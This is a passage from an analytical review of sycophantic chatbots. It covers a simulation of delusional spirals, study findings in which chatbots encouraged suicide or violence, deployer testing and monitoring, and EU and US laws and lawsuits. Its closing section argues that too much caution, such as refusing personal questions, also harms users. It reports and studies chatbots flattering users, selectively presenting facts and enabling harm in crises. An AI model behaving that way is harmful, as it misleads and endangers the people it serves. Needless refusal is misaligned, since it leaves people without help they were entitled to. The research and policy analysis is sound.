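Case studies can't show whether sycophancy is enough to create a delusional spiral. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. A simulated user starts out 50% confident that vaccines are safe, which they are in the simulation. In each round, the user says "safe" or "dangerous" with probabilities that match their current belief. The chatbot responds by reporting one of two facts. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it, as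 a rare allergic reaction might. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot picked the fact at random.

Each fact multiplies the user's odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in the direction it points. To become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, the user needs 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones, because 1.5¹² is about 130 and 1.5¹¹ is about 86. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%.

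A sycophantic chatbot instead reports whichever fact best supports the opinion the user just stated. Even if it never lies, it can report a misleading fact whenever at least one of the two facts is misleading, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time.

| How the chatbot chooses | Misleading fact after user says "safe" | Misleading fact after user says "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 40% | 40% |
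| The true fact that best suits the user | 16% | 64% |
| Any fact that suits the user, even if invented | 0% | 100% |

Once the user leans towards "dangerous", they say so more often, hear more supporting facts, and lean further. Batista and Griffiths had already shown that examples chosen to fit a guess can mislead a rational person. Chandra and colleagues add feedback, so the user's belief affects which facts the chatbot chooses next.

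The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every level of sycophancy. When the chatbot always told users what they wanted to hear and could invent facts, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. A chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies still produced significantly more of these spirals than an impartial one. Limiting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts made spirals rarer but did not prevent them.

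Warning users also helped but did not solve the problem. Warned users knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how sycophantic it was from its replies. If it could invent facts and was sycophantic most of the time, they noticed and stopped learning from it. They were more vulnerable to moderate sycophancy because they still treated some of its replies as evidence. A chatbot limited to true facts could mislead warned users more often than one that invented facts, probably because selective truths are harder to spot.

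This argument describes a mechanism and contains no data on people. The simulated user has no friends, doctor or newspaper to consult. They would also change their mind if they received enough fair evidence, whereas psychiatrists define delusions partly by their resistance to evidence. The model may therefore be better at explaining how a false belief starts than why a delusion persists. It still shows that a developer can't prevent spirals just by ensuring that a chatbot's statements are true.

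### From cases to frequencies

This evidence does not show how often chatbots cause delusions. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases of spirals, and that serious cases have been linked to at least 14 deaths. Those counts depend on who contacts the organisation or attracts a journalist's attention. All 19 users studied by Moore, Anthis and colleagues showed signs of delusions, but the researchers had excluded logs without such signs, so the result can't be used to estimate how common delusions are among users in general.

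Estimates from developers cover far more people, but they measure how many users are in distress, not how many a chatbot has harmed. Diel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress, including suicidal thoughts and delusions. No outside group has verified the figure. Some of these people would have been in the same state without ChatGPT, and some may have found it helpful.

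Diel and colleagues cite a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users had light to moderate dependence on chatbots, but researchers have not yet checked such questionnaires against clinical assessments. Many adapt questions about smartphone or internet addiction, and some don't separate emotional attachment from relying on a chatbot for work. It is also uncertain whether dependence causes anxiety and depression or results from them. In a study that followed 3,843 adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse.

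Research is thinnest on the most serious possible harms. Of the 29 articles on mental health support in a review by Diel and colleagues, 18 tested chatbots' replies to invented messages, and only two examined patients' interactions with chatbots. Of the seven on delusions and psychosis, six were theoretical and one used simulated conversations. Tests with invented messages or simulated conversations don't show what real users do after a dangerous reply. The review covered only harms and did not assess the quality of its studies, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

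### Responses in a crisis

In a crisis, a chatbot needs to acknowledge someone's distress while firmly discouraging them from acting on it. Moore, Anthis and colleagues checked by hand every message that their labelling model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence towards others. The chatbots responded as follows:

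| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or enabled harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The chatbots acknowledged feelings at similar rates in both situations, but they discouraged suicide or self-harm far more often than violence. A chatbot that reliably acknowledges feelings may therefore still fail to discourage violence. The paper says in one passage that chatbots encouraged violence in 17% of cases, but this appears to be the rate at which they discouraged it. All the percentages come from a small number of messages from people who had reported harm, so they don't show how often chatbots fail ordinary users.

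In August 2025, according to Moore, Anthis and colleagues, OpenAI described changes to make ChatGPT more empathetic, direct people to services such as crisis lines, and send conversations for human review when a user might physically harm someone. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, announced an end to open-ended role-play for under-18s. Diel and colleagues report that OpenAI added further protections in October 2025, though early independent analyses still found risks. Several US states have restricted the use of AI in mental health care.

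Later evidence suggests that these changes did not solve the problem. ChatGPT Health was supposed to direct people at high risk to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Mount Sinai reports that when researchers tested it in early 2026, the alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they intended to harm themselves, even though a specific plan usually means greater danger. The researchers tested the service at only one point in time, and OpenAI may have corrected the fault since.

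Even a well-timed crisis message can be insufficient. Many of the users Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied went through repeated crises while talking to chatbots, which suggests that a phone number does not help everyone. The researchers propose that crisis workers could review flagged conversations and join the chat themselves. Their own labelling model shows how difficult that would be. It flagged 81 messages for suicidal thoughts, 69 of them correctly, and 133 for violent thoughts, only 82 of them correctly. Crisis workers would spend much of their time on false alarms about violence, and the researchers don't know how many real crises the model missed, because they checked only the messages it had flagged.

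## What deployers can test, set and be required to do

A clinic, school or employer that offers a chatbot can usually choose the model's instructions, what appears on the screen and when a person takes over. It can also test those choices on people before launch, but it can rarely retrain the model.

### A test before launch

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether its symptom checker should state advice flatly or hedge it. Staff write a set of cases with an answer to each, and doctors judge which answers are right. Staff then write each answer in both styles, changing nothing else. Someone outside the project should confirm that both versions give the same facts and advice, and a few readers should confirm that the flat version sounds more confident. Denecke and Gabarron did not check beforehand whether their two styles sounded different, and people found the tentative answers about as confident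 as the confident ones.

Some of the answers must be wrong, because if all of them were right, the test would favour whichever style persuaded people to accept everything. The clinic then randomly assigns people to the flat style, the hedged style or no chatbot. People in the last group can use whatever they normally would at home. Everyone decides whether to stay at home or see a doctor that day.

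A test like this contains far more wrong advice than real use does, so its overall score can favour the wrong style. In this invented example, half the advice in the test is wrong, but the chatbot is right 90% of the time in real use:

| | Flat style | Hedged style |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 90% | 85% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 60% | 50% |
| Right decisions in the test | 65% | 67.5% |
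| Right decisions in real use | 85% | 81.5% |

The hedged style scores better in the test but would lead to more mistakes in the clinic. The clinic should therefore measure the two acceptance rates separately and combine them using the chatbot's real accuracy.

The deployer should also consider how much harm each kind of mistake does. Among 1,000 real users, the hedged style would make 45 more people reject right advice and 10 fewer accept wrong advice. The hedged style is still the better choice if accepting wrong advice does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, as it easily could when the wrong advice is to stay at home with a serious illness.

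Scripted answers can't show what happens when users forget to mention a symptom, so the clinic should follow up with a trial of the live chatbot. The clinic shouldn't rely on an AI to play the patients, because in Bean and colleagues' study the simulated patients did much better than real people.

### How many people a test needs

The number of people needed in each group, *n*, depends mainly on how small a difference the clinic wants to detect:

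**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the acceptance rates under the two styles. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the styles don't differ, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). If each person sees one piece of wrong advice, the formula gives:

| Fall in acceptance of wrong advice | People per group |
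|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | about 95 |
| 60% to 50% | about 385 |
| 60% to 55% | about 1,530 |

The clinic needs 1,155 people, with 385 in each of three groups. Paying them $6 each, the rate in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, would cost about $7,000.

Showing each person several wrong answers reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next. With four wrong answers per person and a correlation of 0.3 between each person's responses, the clinic would need about 183 people per group instead of 385.

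Showing that a hedge improves decisions overall is much harder than showing that it reduces overreliance. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, a fall of 1.1 percentage points in acceptance of right advice cancels out the benefit of a 10-point fall in acceptance of wrong advice. Detecting a fall in acceptance of right advice from 90% to 88.9% takes about 12,000 people per group if each person sees one right answer. A clinic can therefore test whether a hedge reduces overreliance, but only a large service can measure the fall in acceptance of right advice precisely enough to tell whether the hedge improves decisions overall.

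### Warnings that lower trust

The easiest safeguard to add is a line such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* reports an experiment with 500 American adults that compared this line with longer warnings about using chatbots for health information. For the longer warnings, 384 people read a series of cards, each describing a risk, giving an example conversation and explaining what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, and some of this group also read about how language models work. The other 116 saw only the short disclaimer. Everyone then read the same five health conversations.

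On five-point scales, average trust was 2.73 among people who had read the cards and 3.13 among those who had not. Warnings specific to health lowered trust more than general ones, while explaining how the models work made no clear difference. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

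What people wrote about the cards suggests a reason: many concluded that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. The researchers suggest linking each warning to an action, such as checking a particular kind of source or asking a professional.

The effects also depended on how well people already understood language models. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, people with the least understanding trusted the models most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most among people with the least understanding, which is probably good. Only people who understood the models well became more confident in their own judgement.

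The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and managing a condition. They had no detectable effect on people's preference when they were lonely and wanted company, the only task for which people preferred the chatbot throughout. A warning about false information may seem irrelevant to someone who mainly wants to be heard.

The experiment measured attitudes after one reading, so it can't show whether people made better decisions. Lower trust could lead them to reject right and wrong advice equally, as a blanket hedge can. Unchanged confidence in their own judgement isn't necessarily a failure, because someone who has been using a chatbot unwisely ought to become less sure of it. Everyone without the cards saw the short disclaimer, so the results don't show whether the disclaimer has any effect.

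### Controls within the conversation

A deployer can instruct a model to put accuracy before agreement. This greatly reduced sycophancy in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, although the models' replies became colder unless the prompt also asked for warmth. The evidence that such prompts improve people's decisions is much weaker, since Naveed and Fain found no detectable difference in the emails people wrote. A prompt that requires disagreement is riskier, because the chatbot would argue even with users who are right. In Batista and Griffiths' number game, players also learned less from examples chosen to contradict them than from examples chosen at random. Asking the chatbot for a fair sample of the evidence seems better.

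It clearly makes sense for a health chatbot to ask questions before giving advice, because users often leave out important symptoms. Sayres and colleagues showed that people will answer such questions, but did not show that they then make better decisions. The evidence is stronger in tutoring, where learners in a study by Asher and colleagues scored higher after answering a tutor's questions than after reading explanations.

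Deployers can also set fixed escalation rules. For example, software could show an emergency message whenever someone reports chest pain and breathlessness. The message would appear regardless of the model's reply or tone, even if the user blamed the symptoms on indigestion. But the rule works only if the user mentions the symptoms and the software recognises them.

Rules for rare crises also produce many false alarms. Suppose 150 of 100,000 users are in severe distress, the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would raise 135 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Showing every flagged user a helpline number costs little, but having a counsellor join every flagged conversation would be expensive and, for many users, intrusive.

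A chatbot can also express uncertainty by saying what would change its advice. A patient told to "go to hospital if the pain spreads to your arm" knows when to act, whereas a patient told only "I'm not sure" has to work out what to do. Experiments on hedges give some indirect support for this approach. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people caught many more errors when the AI described exactly what it had done, even though it sounded no less confident. A direct test in triage would give patients the same advice with either a general hedge or a specific condition, and record whether they acted correctly when the condition was met.

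### Human review and time limits

Adding a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer catches mistakes. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study had the final say over whom to interview, but copied the AI's moderate racial bias almost exactly. The clinicians in the Therabot trial read every message and could correct false medical advice, which takes far more staff time.

Deployers can add a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes reviewers think before they accept an AI's answer. For example, a recruiter might have to choose a shortlist before seeing the AI's. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* cites evidence that such steps can reduce overreliance, though their effects vary between tasks and people. An employer can check its reviewers by occasionally planting a bad recommendation in a practice case and recording who overrules it.

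Little direct evidence supports limits on session length. Fang and colleagues' trial linked longer daily use to loneliness and dependence, but couldn't show which caused which. A reminder to take a break after three hours, which some laws now require, would never appear for someone who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes every night and feels unable to stop. Researchers could test limits by randomly assigning people different daily time limits and tracking whether they turned to friends, another chatbot or nobody.

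### Monitoring after launch

A chatbot that passes its test may behave differently after the developer updates the model. Ordinary accuracy benchmarks may not detect the change. Naveed and Fain's four versions did about equally well on neutral questions, although some deferred to users far more than others. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update did not detect its sycophancy.

A deployer can rerun a fixed set of conversations whenever the model or its instructions change. By the formula above, about 290 conversations per version are enough to detect a rise from 20% to 30% in how often the model agrees with a user's mistake. The test costs little because it needs no participants. The set should include users who are right, users who are wrong, long conversations, and accounts with stored memories.

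These checks can show that the chatbot's manner has changed, but not how the change affects people. If the change is large, the deployer should repeat at least part of the original test. The deployer can also keep a randomly chosen 5% of users on the old version for a few weeks, if the developer still offers it. Without this comparison group, a clinic that updated its chatbot in November might blame the new model for a rise in hospital visits caused by flu.

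Satisfaction scores are a poor way to detect harmful chatbot behaviour because users can rate it highly. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with signs that they had adopted a false belief. A clinic would learn more by counting the people who needed emergency care after its chatbot told them to stay at home, and a school by checking how students do without the chatbot. These results take time to collect, so the deployer also needs people to read a random sample of conversations, including ones that nobody complained about.

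### Laws that reach a chatbot's manner

The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and that each case needs its own assessment. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

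A sycophantic chatbot could therefore break this law, but the threshold is high. The small shifts in political attitudes that Rathje and colleagues measured would probably not count as significant harm. There would be a much stronger case against a chatbot that repeatedly endorsed a suicidal user's reasons for dying.

The Act also has rules for "high-risk" uses. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists these uses, including software that filters job applications, evaluates what students have learned, or sets priorities among emergency patients. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of official examples, includes a chatbot that judges how urgently people contacting a mental health crisis service need help. A chatbot that explains algebra or helps a job seeker write a CV doesn't appear to be on the list. Software that counts as a medical device can be high-risk under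 separate product rules.

For these uses, *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, overrule it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This could apply to how a system words its output, since a label such as "strong match" may encourage a recruiter to stop thinking. But the rule concerns people assigned to oversee the system, so it would help a recruiter who uses hiring software more directly than a patient who reads a chatbot's advice alone.

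These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list and on 2 August 2028 for those under product rules. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly. An employer that swaps the model in an older hiring tool will therefore need to know whether the swap counts as a significant design change.

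Compliance will also be hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a screen has a warning and an override button, but would need an experiment with planted errors to find out whether anyone uses them well.

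Illinois regulates chatbots' manner more directly. Its *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may use AI for tasks such as keeping records, but may not let it take part in "therapeutic communication" with clients. The act defines that term to include offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress in a clinical or professional setting. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation.

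The Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to provide therapy, so it may forbid a clinic's chatbot from comforting a patient but allow a general chatbot to do so in the same words.

### Laws that require disclosure or a crisis plan

Other laws mostly require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. The AI Act has such a rule, and according to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, the EU did not postpone it when it postponed the high-risk duties. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with AI labels suggests that such a notice does little to weaken the effect of a chatbot agreeing with its users.

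The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not those used only for customer service or business operations. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide, publish its details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

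From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts. ZwillGen, a law firm, takes this to mean that simple keyword filters won't be enough.

SB 243 contains no rule on warmth, confidence or agreement. The July 2025 draft, which came closer, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from using emotional manipulation to maximise engagement, according to the California Legislature's analysis *SB 243*. Another California Legislature analysis shows that this rule covered rewards delivered at unpredictable times and encouragement to use the chatbot more. But the draft wouldn't clearly have covered a chatbot that endorsed a user's delusion without trying to prolong the conversation.

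New York has a similar law on AI companions. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, since November 2025 the law has required a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and a notice that the companion isn't human, shown at the start of every interaction and every three hours.

American rules on hiring and medical devices generally don't address wording either. Federal law bars employers from discriminating by race or sex, whether or not software recommended the decision. In 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers using automated hiring tools to commission bias audits and tell applicants about the tools. An audit of a tool's scores could still miss a label that changes how recruiters treat those scores.

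The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device mainly according to its intended use. A chatbot sold to treat depression may therefore need FDA review, while one sold for relaxation may not, even if both talk to users in the same way. In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed mental-health devices that use generative AI.

### Lawsuits over agreeable chatbots

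State attorneys general have gone further than these laws by treating sycophancy as a danger to consumers. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta to ask for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). The letter demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Bloomberg Government, *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*).

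Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. The eight states' main claim is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

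These are allegations, and the states could win without the court deciding how agreeable a chatbot may be. If the court found only that OpenAI misled the public about safety, the company might have to change its advertising more than its model. The cases could still affect chatbots' manner by giving developers a financial reason to measure sycophancy and act on what they find.

### Dividing responsibility

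The developer controls a model's training, its default manner and the timing of updates. The deployer chooses the model's instructions, knows who the users are and can see what happens to them. If a clinic tells a model to reassure everyone and it reassures someone having a heart attack, much of the fault is the clinic's. If an update makes the model defer to patients' relatives, the developer caused the problem, but a clinic that never tested the new version shares the blame.

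The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the "provider", the company that places a system on the market under its own name, and fewer on the "deployer", which uses it. A firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model is usually the tool's provider, and the employer is its deployer. Article 14 lets the provider build safeguards into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A recruiter with 200 applications to read before lunch may accept a recommendation that one with more time would check carefully, and the provider has little control over recruiters' workloads.

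Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after launch. Steptoe, a law firm, reports that the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan. Until then, deployers can use their contracts to ask for much of what they need. The most useful terms would probably be advance notice of updates, continued access to the old version while they test the new one, and the developer's own results on sycophancy.

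### The cost of too much caution

A deployer worried about lawsuits may make its chatbot refuse personal questions or send everyone to a doctor, which protects the company more than its users. Many Americans who need mental health care don't receive it, so a chatbot that only says "please see a therapist" may leave someone with no help.

The Illinois law has the same problem. Read plainly, it would stop a clinic from offering a chatbot like Therabot because such chatbots talk to patients directly, even though Therabot improved patients' symptoms under close clinical supervision. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would create a limited exemption for research. The exemption could help establish which chatbots are safe enough to allow, but patients outside the studies would still have to wait for access.

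Caution can also do harm in triage. Suppose that 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 users have an emergency. Under one escalation rule, the chatbot sends 16 of them to hospital, along with 100 people who don't need to go. Under a more cautious rule, it sends 19 of them and 400 others. The more cautious rule catches three more emergencies but causes 300 more unnecessary trips, or 100 for each extra emergency caught. If missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, as in the earlier triage example, the more cautious rule does more harm than good.

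That calculation assumes that everyone follows the advice. If 60% of people follow the first rule's advice, between nine and ten of the 20 emergencies reach hospital. If the stricter rule's extra false alarms lower that share to 50%, no more emergencies reach hospital than under the first rule.
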